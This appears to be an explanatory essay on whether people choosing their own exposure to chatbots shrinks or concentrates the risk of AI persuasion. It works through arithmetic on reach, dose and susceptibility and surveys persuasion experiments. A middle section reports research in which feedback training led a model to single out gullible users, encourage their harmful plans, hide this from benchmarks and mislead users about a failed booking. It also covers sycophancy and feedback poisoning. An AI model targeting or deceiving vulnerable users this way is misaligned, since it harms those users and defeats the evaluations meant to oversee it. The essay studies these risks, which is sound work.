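# Does self-selection shrink or concentrate the risk of AI persuasion?

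## What AI persuasion risk is, and two claims about who chooses exposure

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system shapes people's beliefs, preferences or actions through what it writes or says to them. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce fluent replies. A chatbot can answer each objection, at any hour, for very little money per conversation. Researchers and governments worry that this will let someone swing an election or commit fraud on a large scale. They also worry about people who come to believe strange or dangerous things after months of talking with a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

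These worries concern people in very different positions. A member of an online survey panel is paid a small fee to debate immigration policy for ten minutes with a chatbot that researchers have instructed to change the panellist's mind. The panellist then fills in a questionnaire. Someone else lives alone and talks to a chatbot every night, sometimes for hours, about work, family and whether to trust the neighbours, without being paid or recruited to do so.

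Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the best evidence of AI's persuasiveness comes from experiments with paid participants. Whether the findings apply to someone who talks to an AI every night depends partly on the choice to have the conversation, which the experiments remove.

### Persuasion, manipulation and what experiments measure

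El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. They distinguish it from other forms of influence, such as coercion, which uses threats or incentives that a person cannot resist, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

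On their account, persuasion has two main forms. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. In practice the two forms mix. For example, a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence for exercise while shaming the client about their body.

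Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and excludes manipulation. The wider usage fits the question of self-selection better, because good and bad arguments can both sway a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night, and often nobody checks which are which.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, even if they end up better off. Rational persuasion can respect their judgement and still end badly. For example, someone might use a good argument to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal, when neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A large persuasive effect is therefore not enough to show harm. Accordingly, a newer Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), measures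 both how often a model uses manipulative cues and how much participants' beliefs or behaviour change.

Most experiments measure only change, usually in attitude. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a typical design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. A few experiments also measure behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues tracked real donations to charity, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines whether people signed real petitions.

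An attitude score of this kind measures movement towards a position that the researcher chose beforehand, but nobody chose one for the nightly conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues also count reinforcing a belief as persuasion, and they note that chatbots can persuade without being designed to. By their definition, a chatbot has persuaded a user who already half believed that coworkers were plotting if its sympathetic replies made the user certain of it, a change that a survey about immigration policy would not detect.

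### The vocabulary of exposure

Coffee in an office can illustrate the difference between forced exposure and self-selection. Suppose a manager gives every employee a double espresso at four in the afternoon, watches them drink it, and asks the next morning how they slept. This is *forced exposure*, because the person running the test decides who gets the coffee. If the manager instead lets employees use the coffee machine as they like, some will have a coffee at four, some will go back for another, and some will have none. This is *self-selection*, in which people decide for themselves whether, how often and for how long to expose themselves.

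The *average treatment effect* is the mean change that exposure causes across everyone in the sample. In the office, it is the average sleep lost per person because of the manager's espresso, including the tea drinkers who would never have chosen it. The *selectors* are the people who would have gone to the machine anyway. They might lose less sleep than the average because they are used to caffeine. They might also lose more, perhaps because they want coffee at four after a bad night's sleep and the coffee will make them sleep badly again. We can't tell which is true from the office average.

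*Reach* is the share of the office that drinks any coffee after four. *Dose* is how much each person drinks. For chatbots, researchers can measure it in conversations, messages or hours. *Susceptibility* is how much a given dose affects a given person. One employee sleeps soundly after three cups, while another lies awake after one.

Political scientists worked on this problem well before chatbots. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, distinguished the average treatment effect from the separate effects on people who would and would not take up the treatment outside the experiment. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, objects that experiments on political messages usually require participants to view them, which rules out self-selection, so the estimates may differ systematically from the effects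 of voluntary viewing. Survey participants have chosen to do paid research, but that is different from wanting to argue with a chatbot about immigration.

The amount of exposure complicates this further, because a hundred conversations may differ from one in more than quantity. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes two assumptions that researchers on partisan media have generally accepted: the effect of one exposure may fade quickly, and the effects of many exposures accumulate. A one-off experiment may seem reassuring if its effect fades, but if effects accumulate, the risk also depends on who comes back for more conversations.

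Who the "selectors" are depends on what they are choosing. The people who would volunteer for a political debate with a chatbot may be news enthusiasts with settled opinions, while those who would choose a chatbot as a nightly companion may have no interest in politics.

### The discount view

The discount view is that real persuasive effects are smaller than experiments suggest because people choose whether to engage. Simon holds this view, arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Ben Tappin also holds it, and he co-authored the Hackenburg experiments, so it is hard to attribute the view to ignorance of how well chatbots perform. The strongest form of the argument is as follows.

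1. A message must reach people before it can move them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, follow the political scientist John Zaller in calling the two steps "receive" and "accept".
2. Experiments with forced exposure guarantee that participants receive the message, and measure only how far they accept it.
3. Outside experiments people have to opt in, and few will opt in to a long conversation with a chatbot that is trying to change their politics.
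4. Those who do opt in are not so much more susceptible than everyone else that they make up for the people who stay away.
5. Therefore the total effect in the real world falls well short of the experimental average multiplied by the whole population.

The third premise gets most of the attention. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, observes that people are busy and mostly not very interested in politics, so only a fraction of those willing to sit through a short advertisement may be willing to talk with a chatbot for five or ten minutes. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect most people to keep consuming rather little political news, however widely AI spreads. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says it is unclear how much people will choose to have such conversations.

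The fourth premise is easier to overlook, but the argument fails without it. If one person in fifty opted in, and those people were fifty times as easy to persuade as the average participant, the low reach would not reduce the risk at all. A difference that large is hard to believe, but ruling out smaller ones takes an argument. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* comes closest to providing one. It contends that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its power to persuade each of them. But this compares messages, so it doesn't supply the comparison between people that the fourth premise needs.

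Tappin also argues that a chatbot's effect on society should be measured against what would have happened without it. A campaign that uses a persuasive chatbot might otherwise have bought advertisements or sent canvassers to the same voters. In that case, only the chatbot's advantage over the advertisements or canvassers counts as new influence.

### The concentration view

The concentration view also starts from the fact that people choose their own exposure, but its more pessimistic conclusion is that self-selection concentrates exposure and harm in a susceptible minority that averages conceal. *Technological folie à deux*, by a group of psychiatrists and AI researchers (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest statement of this view. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The premises below also draw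 on others who argue in the same direction.

1. People set their own dose, and isolation and loneliness push it up.
2. Some of the same people are more susceptible to each conversation. They may trust the chatbot as a friend, form confident beliefs on thin evidence, or have nobody nearby who would question what they have come to think.
3. Exposure feeds on itself. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, that is, agreeing with users and flattering them. The user's belief hardens, the hardened belief goes back into the conversation, and the chatbot's replies adapt to it. Meanwhile contact with other people shrinks, which is a reason to talk to the chatbot more.
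4. The effects of repeated conversations accumulate faster than they fade.
5. An average over people who each had one assigned conversation contains few members of this minority, and gives them only a sliver of their usual dose.
6. Therefore a small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a small group.

Stanford University (2026) describes the third premise as a vicious circle in which people with small social networks start using AI companions intensely and end up lonelier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about safety checks. A filter that inspects replies one at a time may approve each one but miss the repeated endorsement and the slow build-up of personal disclosures that a system could later exploit.

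The premises are plausible, and reports of harm among heavy users make them somewhat urgent, but the argument could fail in two ways. First, heavy use may be a symptom of illness. Someone who is becoming ill might talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and would have got worse even without the chatbot. Second, the people with the most exposure may benefit from it. If lonely people use chatbots the most, they may also get most of whatever comfort chatbots provide, so the argument needs evidence that the effect on them is harmful as well as that their exposure is high.

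### Three things "risk" can mean

If both arguments are sound, they may not disagree, because people use "risk" for at least three different quantities.

One measure of the risk is the net shift in a population's views, meaning all the changes in one direction minus all the changes in the other. Chen and colleagues use this measure when they ask what it costs to persuade one more voter. Reach matters a great deal to this total, because a large effect on very few people adds little to it.

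Another is the number of people seriously harmed. It counts each person who crosses some threshold, such as having a psychotic episode, losing savings to fraud, or developing what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls pathological emotional dependence. Benefits to other people are not subtracted, so one user who quits smoking on a chatbot's advice does not offset another user's breakdown. Averages are also a poor way to find the people harmed. If a service with ten million users seriously harms one in every hundred thousand, it harms a hundred people, and a survey experiment with five thousand participants would most likely include none of them.

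The remaining meaning is the chance of changing a close collective outcome, such as an election. This depends on the size of the shift relative to the margin. If a town votes 50,100 to 49,900 in a referendum, the result reverses if 101 people on the winning side switch, even if most residents never spoke to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the campaign that shifts opinion most effectively can win a close election. But two rival campaigns with equally good chatbots may persuade many voters without changing the result.

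The discount view is about the total shift that AI persuasion causes. It is less reassuring about close elections, since even a heavily discounted effect can still exceed a narrow margin. The concentration view is about how many people are seriously harmed, and proving it would not settle whether chatbots can swing a national vote. The two views are compatible. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) combines them in its account of false and extreme content on social media. It argues that the typical user's exposure is low, that a motivated fringe accounts for most of the exposure, and that the danger is greatest in that fringe. Brendan Nyhan also co-wrote *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*.

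The two views do conflict over people who already talk to a chatbot every night. The discount view's third premise concerns a chatbot that has to win its audience, but these people are already listening. If the chatbot's replies began to favor a party or a cause, whether by a company's design or by accident, reach would no longer be an obstacle, and the people the concentration view describes would be exposed the most. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prolonged interaction allows persuasion in increments too small to notice. Chen and colleagues, whose framework supplied the discount view's first premise, tested only single conversations, and they think it very likely that chatbots will grow more persuasive as users come to trust them and become attached to them.

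## How selection changes averages and totals: the arithmetic

Proponents of the discount view multiply an experiment's average effect by the small share of people who would choose the conversation. That product is correct only if those people respond like everyone else. If they don't, one line of algebra gives the size of the error, and much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether the error is positive or negative.

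### The identity

We can describe each person in a population with two numbers. The first, D, is 1 if the person engages with the chatbot when free to choose, and 0 otherwise. The second, the effect, is how many points the person's view would shift if they had the conversation. Even people who would never choose to talk to a chatbot have an effect.

D × effect is each person's actual shift, which equals the effect for people who engage and zero for everyone else. Its mean over the whole population, E[D × effect], is the influence per head.

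Statisticians define the covariance of two quantities as the mean of their product minus the product of their means. So Cov(D, effect) = E[D × effect] − E[D] × E[effect]. The mean of D is the share of people who engage, which is reach. The mean of the effect is the average treatment effect. Rearranging gives:

**influence per head = E[D × effect] = reach × average treatment effect + Cov(D, effect)**

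This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any population and any chatbot.

The discount view's estimate is reach × average treatment effect, and adding the covariance corrects it. The covariance equals reach × (mean effect on people who engage − average treatment effect), so it is positive if those people are easier to move than average and negative if they are harder to move. If a tenth of the population engages, and those people move 3 points further than the average person would, the covariance is 0.3 points per head.

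Forced exposure sets D to 1 for everyone, so reach is 1. The covariance is zero because D doesn't vary, which leaves only the average treatment effect.

Leeper (2016), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, describes the average treatment effect as a weighted mean of the effect on people who would choose a message and the effect on people who wouldn't. Many different pairs of effects have the same mean, so the average from a forced experiment doesn't determine the average under free choice. Suppose a forced experiment finds an average shift of 5 points, and a tenth of people would choose the conversation. If everyone would shift 5 points, the average shift across the whole population under free choice is 0.5 points. If the choosers would shift 50 points and everyone else zero, the free-choice average is 5 points. If the choosers would shift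 zero and everyone else about 5.6 points, the free-choice average is zero.

Even the highest of these cases does not exceed 5, the forced average. Forced exposure reaches everyone and free choice reaches only the selectors, so the two totals differ by however much the people who stay away would have shifted. As long as those people would not, on balance, have shifted backwards, free choice can't produce the larger total, however susceptible the selectors are. The discount view's premise that selectors do not make up for the people who stay away therefore needs little argument when each person has one conversation. Coppock (2016) looked for backward shifts across 20 experiments and found none in any subgroup defined by demographics, prior attitudes or both. Some individuals may still react against a message, but to change the result, their backward shifts would have to outweigh the forward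 shifts of everyone else who stays away.

That limit disappears once people set their own dose. D can't exceed 1, but someone can have a hundred conversations. If every conversation moves a given person by the same amount, the identity keeps its form:

**influence per head = mean dose × mean susceptibility + Cov(dose, susceptibility)**

Susceptibility here means the shift per conversation. If the people who talk to a chatbot every night are also the most susceptible, the covariance between susceptibility and number of conversations can be very large, and the total shift can exceed any that a single assigned conversation would produce.

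Both versions assume that a conversation has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or a researcher assigned it. Leeper also needs this assumption to estimate the effect on selectors. It could be false, since people may warm to a message simply because they picked it. Wells (1964), in *The Effect of Choice Between Messages on Attitude Change*, tested this on 317 undergraduates. Some were given one message to read, and others chose between two. The experimenter stressed or challenged the choice for some of those who chose. Wells expected attitudes to change more as the choice became more prominent, but the groups did not differ significantly. The two messages were very similar, which Wells thought had made the choice too easy to matter. The study is therefore weak support for the assumption, especially since choosing a companion to talk to every night is a much bigger choice than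 picking a text about civil defence.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. In a population of 1,000,000, one conversation shifts each of 980,000 people by 5 points and each of the other 20,000, the susceptible group, by 15. If researchers assign everyone one conversation, the mean shift is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 15 = 5.2 points.

If people choose whether to talk to the chatbot, 5% of the 980,000 do so once. Those 49,000 people shift 5 points each, which makes 245,000 points. Half of the susceptible group, 10,000 people, talk to it often and shift 60 points each in all, which adds 600,000. The total shift is 845,000 points, or about 0.85 per person across the whole population.

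The mean shift is less than a sixth of the forced experiment's estimate, which supports the discount view. But 71% of the total shift falls on 1% of the people.

Suppose also that harm begins at 40 points. Nobody in the forced test shifts more than 15 points, so there are no cases of harm in that test, while free choice produces 10,000. A larger sample would not help, because even if the researchers assigned a conversation to every one of the million people, nobody would get the dose that causes harm.

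The identity shows where the 0.85 comes from. Reach is 5.9%, so reach × average treatment effect is about 0.31 points. If the 10,000 heavy users had stopped after one conversation, the mean would have been about 0.40, so the covariance adds 0.09. The remaining 0.45 comes from the heavy users' repeat conversations. More than half of the influence in this example therefore depends on dose, which a test with one conversation per person does not measure.

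The 60 could instead be 2, perhaps because the people who keep coming back have heard all the arguments before. The 15 points could be an average over the susceptible group, where the half who stay away would shift 28 points in an assigned conversation and the half who choose to talk shift only 2, however often they return. The forced test still gives 5.2. Under free choice, the total is now 265,000 points, or about 0.27 per person. The heavy users account for about 7.5% of that total, nobody shifts by close to 40 points, and the covariance is slightly negative, at −0.04.

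| Scenario | Mean shift per head | Share of the shift falling on the 10,000 heavy users | People past 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has one assigned conversation; heavy users shift 15 | 5.2 | 2.9% | 0 |
| Free choice; heavy users shift 60 | 0.85 | 71% | 10,000 |
| Free choice; heavy users shift 2 | 0.27 | 7.5% | 0 |

The discount view is right about the total in both free-choice rows. Mean opinion differs by little more than half a point between the two rows, so a pollster who tracked only the mean might struggle to tell them apart, even though one population has 10,000 casualties and the other has none. The difference comes entirely from how far the selectors move, and there are reasonable arguments that they would move either less or more than other people.

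### Why selectors might be harder to move

The psychologist Carl Hovland raised the problem in 1959, in an article on why experiments and surveys gave conflicting results about attitude change. In a passage Leeper quotes, he wrote that in ordinary life "the outstanding phenomenon is the limitation of the audience" to people who expose themselves to a message.

People who choose to see a message often agree with it already. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) describe an experiment in which researchers attributed the same headlines to different news organisations. Republicans and conservatives tended to choose the stories labelled Fox News, while Democrats and liberals avoided them. This held even for stories about travel and sport. Bennett and Iyengar argued that as audiences split into like-minded groups, messages become less likely to do anything except reinforce existing views. They allowed that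 inattentive people without a party might still change their minds about a big story that reached them through every channel at once.

The same could happen with chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot to make the case for lower immigration probably favours it already, and a person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can move only 5 points towards the top. The covariance would then be negative. But this depends on what the researcher measures. A person who already agrees may have plenty of room to become more certain or more willing to act, and the concentration view is largely about those changes.

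John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* gives a different reason for a negative covariance. In his receive-accept-sample model, people receive messages, accept some of them, and answer survey questions by sampling from what they have accepted. *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (Magazinnik, 2020) sets out the model's four axioms, two of which matter here. According to the reception axiom, people who are more mentally engaged with an issue are more likely to encounter and understand messages about it. According to the resistance axiom, people resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict.

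Together, these axioms imply that the people a message reaches most easily are also the best equipped to reject it. For example, a message might conflict with the values of three equally large groups. The least informed group receives it 10% of the time and, when it does, accepts it 80% of the time. For the middle group, both figures are 50%. The best informed group receives it 90% of the time and accepts it 10% of the time. Forced exposure would persuade about 47% of people. Average reach is 50%, so multiplying the two, as the discount view does, gives about 23%. The message actually persuades only 14%, because the negative covariance between reach and acceptance lowers the result by another 9 percentage points.

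The evidence for Zaller's model is mixed. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it on the Canadian election of 1988, which turned on a free trade agreement with the United States. Reception worked roughly as Zaller described. Among the best-informed third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least-informed third. But they found no support for the second part of the model, which makes the covariance negative. Among voters who had received the messages, the better informed were no more likely than others to form an opinion in line with their predispositions. One election can't refute a general theory, though Dobrzynska and Blais point to another researcher's study of thirteen cases with broadly similar results.

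In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) maintained that the core model of his 1992 book was sound but conceded that the book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. These are the positions on public issues that people report in surveys after following politicians they trust. The book had neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape.

That concession matters for chatbots because the model fits a campaign's chatbot arguing about tariffs fairly well, but not a nightly conversation about whether a sister is lying about money. Political knowledge has little to do with who has that nightly conversation, and the user has no party label to show that a reply conflicts with their values. Under the resistance axiom, people who lack such information generally accept what they hear. So the model gives a reason to expect resistance from people who would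 volunteer for a political debate, but little reason to expect it from people who use a chatbot as a companion.

### Why selectors might be easier to move

Economists usually start by expecting the opposite, which they call selection on gains. If a training course raises some people's wages more than others', and people have some idea of how much they would gain, those with the most to gain will tend to enrol. Heckman (2022), in *MTE as Generator*, constructs an example in which the average treatment effect is 0.2000 but the effect on people who take the treatment is 0.2353. Heckman calls the difference, 0.0353, the sorting gain. Multiplying it by reach gives the covariance in the identity.

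Economists recognised in the 1980s that the average effect and the effect on participants answer different policy questions, although much applied work continued to assume that everyone responds alike (Cornelissen et al., 2016). A government that wanted to put a persuasive chatbot in every classroom would need the average treatment effect, while a regulator who wants to know what an existing companion app does to its users needs the effect on selectors.

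Selection on gains does not automatically carry over to persuasion. In the wage example, people choose the course for the outcome the economist measures. Few people open a chatbot to have their views changed. They want company, help with a letter, or an answer about a rash. The covariance is positive only if whatever draws them to the chatbot also makes them easier to persuade.

Trust could produce a positive covariance, since someone who considers a chatbot wise and impartial has more reason both to consult it and to believe its answer. So could having an urgent worry and nobody else to ask. People who want to change, such as a smoker looking for reasons to quit, would also contribute to a positive covariance, but without anyone being harmed.

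Agreement with a message can raise the covariance as well as lower it. People tend to find congenial arguments stronger than uncongenial ones, so Leeper expected a message to move people inclined to choose it more than people inclined to avoid it. An experiment on renewable energy policy then found roughly this pattern. Whether selectors move more or less than average may therefore depend on how much further their views can shift.

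Experience may also make heavy users harder to fool, because they have seen the chatbot invent references or contradict itself. But people who lose trust in a chatbot may stop using it, and the remaining heavy users would then be those who didn't notice the mistakes or didn't mind them.

So AI persuasion probably has no single covariance. It could well be negative for a chatbot that openly argues about party politics and positive for a companion app, and an estimate from one setting would be a poor guide to the other.

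### Whether repeated conversations add up

The 10,000 cases of harm in the worked example depend on heavy users shifting 60 points in all. At 15 points a conversation, four conversations would be enough if each has its full effect and none of it fades.

Neither condition is sure to hold. Later conversations may repeat arguments the person has already heard. If each conversation adds half as much as the one before, the shifts are 15, 7.5, 3.75 and so on, and the total never exceeds 30. The total can pass the harm threshold of 40 only if each conversation adds more than 62.5% of what the previous one added.

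Chen and colleagues asked a chatbot to argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Compared with a placebo video, the conversation shifted participants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.206 points five weeks later, about 57% of the initial effect. The effect of a video of a human advocate faded at nearly the same rate, from 0.349 to 0.196 points, so the fading does not seem specific to chatbots.

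Suppose the effect on a susceptible person in the worked example fades steadily at that rate, and every new conversation adds a full 15 points. If they talk to the chatbot once every five weeks, the effect levels off at about 35 points and never reaches the harm threshold. If they talk to it once a week, the effect passes 40 points at the third conversation and 60 at the fifth. Fading at this rate hardly protects someone who talks to it every night.

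This calculation makes assumptions that favor the concentration view. Two measurements can't establish that an effect fades steadily, and the score taken straight after a conversation may partly reflect what is fresh in the person's mind. According to Zaller's other two axioms, people answer survey questions by averaging the considerations that come to mind, and recent ones come to mind more quickly. If a Monday conversation makes an argument easy to recall, a Tuesday conversation on the same subject may only keep it easy to recall. The person would then score high on both days without their opinion moving any further.

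The effects of repeated conversations add up only if they push in the same direction. A campaign can arrange this by giving its chatbot one message, but a user's nightly conversations move between topics such as work, family and the neighbours. Sycophancy could still push them in one direction by reinforcing whatever the user already suspects. Growing trust might even make later conversations more persuasive than earlier ones. Neither arithmetic nor an experiment with one conversation can show which of these happens, so researchers have to follow people over weeks and vary how much they talk to the chatbot.

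### When the chatbot adapts to susceptible users

So far we have assumed that the chatbot behaves the same way towards everyone and that people differ only in how they respond. This may not hold if a company trains its chatbot on user feedback. If some users give a thumbs-up to replies that are bad for them, training rewards the chatbot for giving those users more such replies.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the cycle with new conversations. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as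 drug use, violence or theft.

When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. The researchers then made the population more realistic by splitting it into "gameable" users, who would reward harmful encouragement, and users who would not. Background descriptions suggested that the gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions differed in ways that did not suggest gullibility.

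Gameable users give encouragement a thumbs-up and other users give it a thumbs-down, so a model gets its highest score by encouraging only the gameable users. This can happen without any designer wanting it.

Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem when Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through them. With 2% of users gameable, the therapy model's scores were no different from those of the original model. Averages can hide this kind of harm even when the sample is representative. If a model misbehaved every time with 2% of users and never with the others, a test on such a sample would show a failure rate of 2%. A benchmark whose questions contain no sign of a gullible user could be even less informative, because it might show no failures at all.

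The remedies they tried worked only in part. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. But when the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, filtering stopped it from falsely telling users that the booking had succeeded, and it learned to talk them out of the trip instead.

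These results are two years old and come from models far weaker than today's chatbots, tested on simulated users whom the researchers had designed to be exploitable. Nearly all the training used exchanges of one or two turns, because training on longer conversations was unstable. The experiment shows that targeting can emerge from ordinary feedback training, but it does not measure how often this happens in commercial products. Still, 2% may be a cautious figure if heavy users also give more feedback. If each of the 10,000 heavy users in the worked example has twenty conversations, they account for 200,000 of the population's 249,000 conversations, or about 80%, although they are only 1% of the people. If all users rate the same share of their conversations, heavy users' tastes will dominate the training.

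A later paper, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), studies the same feedback loop. It reports that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and that an OpenAI disclosure in 2025 drew attention to sycophancy as one of the risks. Its experiments show that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. This harm reaches everyone who uses the model, not just the small group that gave the feedback.

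Personalisation would make targeting easier still. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that learn what each user wants, but warns that such a model could exploit a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities, and could gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. The paper does not test this with an experiment. If it is right, the effect of a conversation depends on what the chatbot has already learned about the person, so a ten-minute experiment with first-time users would not measure the effect on someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year.

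## Experiments that assign people to an AI conversation

Researchers know more about the average treatment effect than about any other quantity in the identity. Roughly a hundred thousand people have taken part in experiments where researchers assigned them to either a political conversation with a chatbot or a comparison condition. Participants can usually leave early, but they don't choose the chatbot, the subject or the side it argues for. These experiments give a fairly precise estimate of how far one conversation moves the average participant, but a much rougher one of how much the effect varies from person to person. That variation matters more for the dispute between the discount view and the concentration view.

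### How far one conversation moves people

In the largest set of experiments, from 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assigned British adults to talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*). The 76,977 participants had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, as some had more than one. The average chatbot moved participants 9.4 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

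Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with GPT-4o. Similarly, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used AI to argue Americans out of conspiracy theories in *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. This is a problem for the discount view, which relies on few people opting in to a long conversation. If a message that takes a minute to read has most of the effect, a campaign can keep much of the persuasion without the conversation, though it still has to get people to read the message.

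Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human experts. The 6,923 people to be persuaded had 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points and the AI about 14. After coaching from the same AI, the debaters moved people only 9.7 points, an improvement that could have been due to chance.

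The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Some of the AI's advantage could also depend on participants being paid, which gave them a reason to read 300-word replies for a quarter of an hour. An unpaid user may skim the replies or close the window.

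Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate. Chatbots running on models from mid-2025 raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20 percentage points, against 13.5 for the video. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found chatbots about as persuasive as such a video. By Tappin's argument, if a campaign would otherwise have shown the video to the same people, only the difference of about 7 points is new influence. A second experiment, without a video, found effects of between 12 points for Grok 4 and 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over two issues.

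Effects also depend heavily on the subject. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments during national elections in three countries. The researchers assigned each voter to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent difference was 8 points for Mark Carney in Canada and 9 for Rafał Trzaskowski in Poland. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. Because these figures compare chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, they overstate the effect either chatbot would have compared with no conversation.

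### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the American election effect lasted that long, according to the published peer-review file for Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

In the longest follow-up, from September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on the ratings was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the human persuaders on donations to charity.

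A drop of that size supports the discount view, but the remaining 1.9 points are more than would be left if the effect faded at a constant rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, almost none would be left after ten months. Even at the slower rate in the earlier tuition experiment, where 57% remained after five weeks, less than 1% would be left. In the follow-up, about 14% remained. The studies differ in their models and subjects, so the comparison is rough, but most of the shift seems to disappear within weeks while a small remainder lasts. The arithmetic for repeated conversations in the previous section was based on a constant rate of fading, so it probably understated what survives in the long run. Two points hardly matter after one conversation, but if the remainders add up, they could matter for someone who has talked to the chatbot two hundred times.

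### Who moved further

People's prior stance makes the clearest difference to how far a chatbot moves them. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. Lin and colleagues found that their chatbots changed candidate preference mostly among supporters of the other side. This is partly because people who already agree with a chatbot have less room to move toward its position.

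This is the best evidence so far for a negative covariance, at least in party politics, because the people who move furthest are also the least likely to seek out the chatbot. If half the participants in the 2025 experiments initially disagreed, the other half must have moved only 3.6 points to produce the average of 9.4. If only this group chose to talk to the chatbot, multiplying reach by the average treatment effect would overstate its influence by a factor of about 2.6. Lin and colleagues say in the peer-review file that getting opposition supporters to talk to a campaign's chatbot will be a major challenge.

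But a chatbot that attracts only people who agree with it could still affect an election by getting them to vote. Lin and colleagues told chatbots talking to Americans to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Neither had a significant effect on the other side's supporters.

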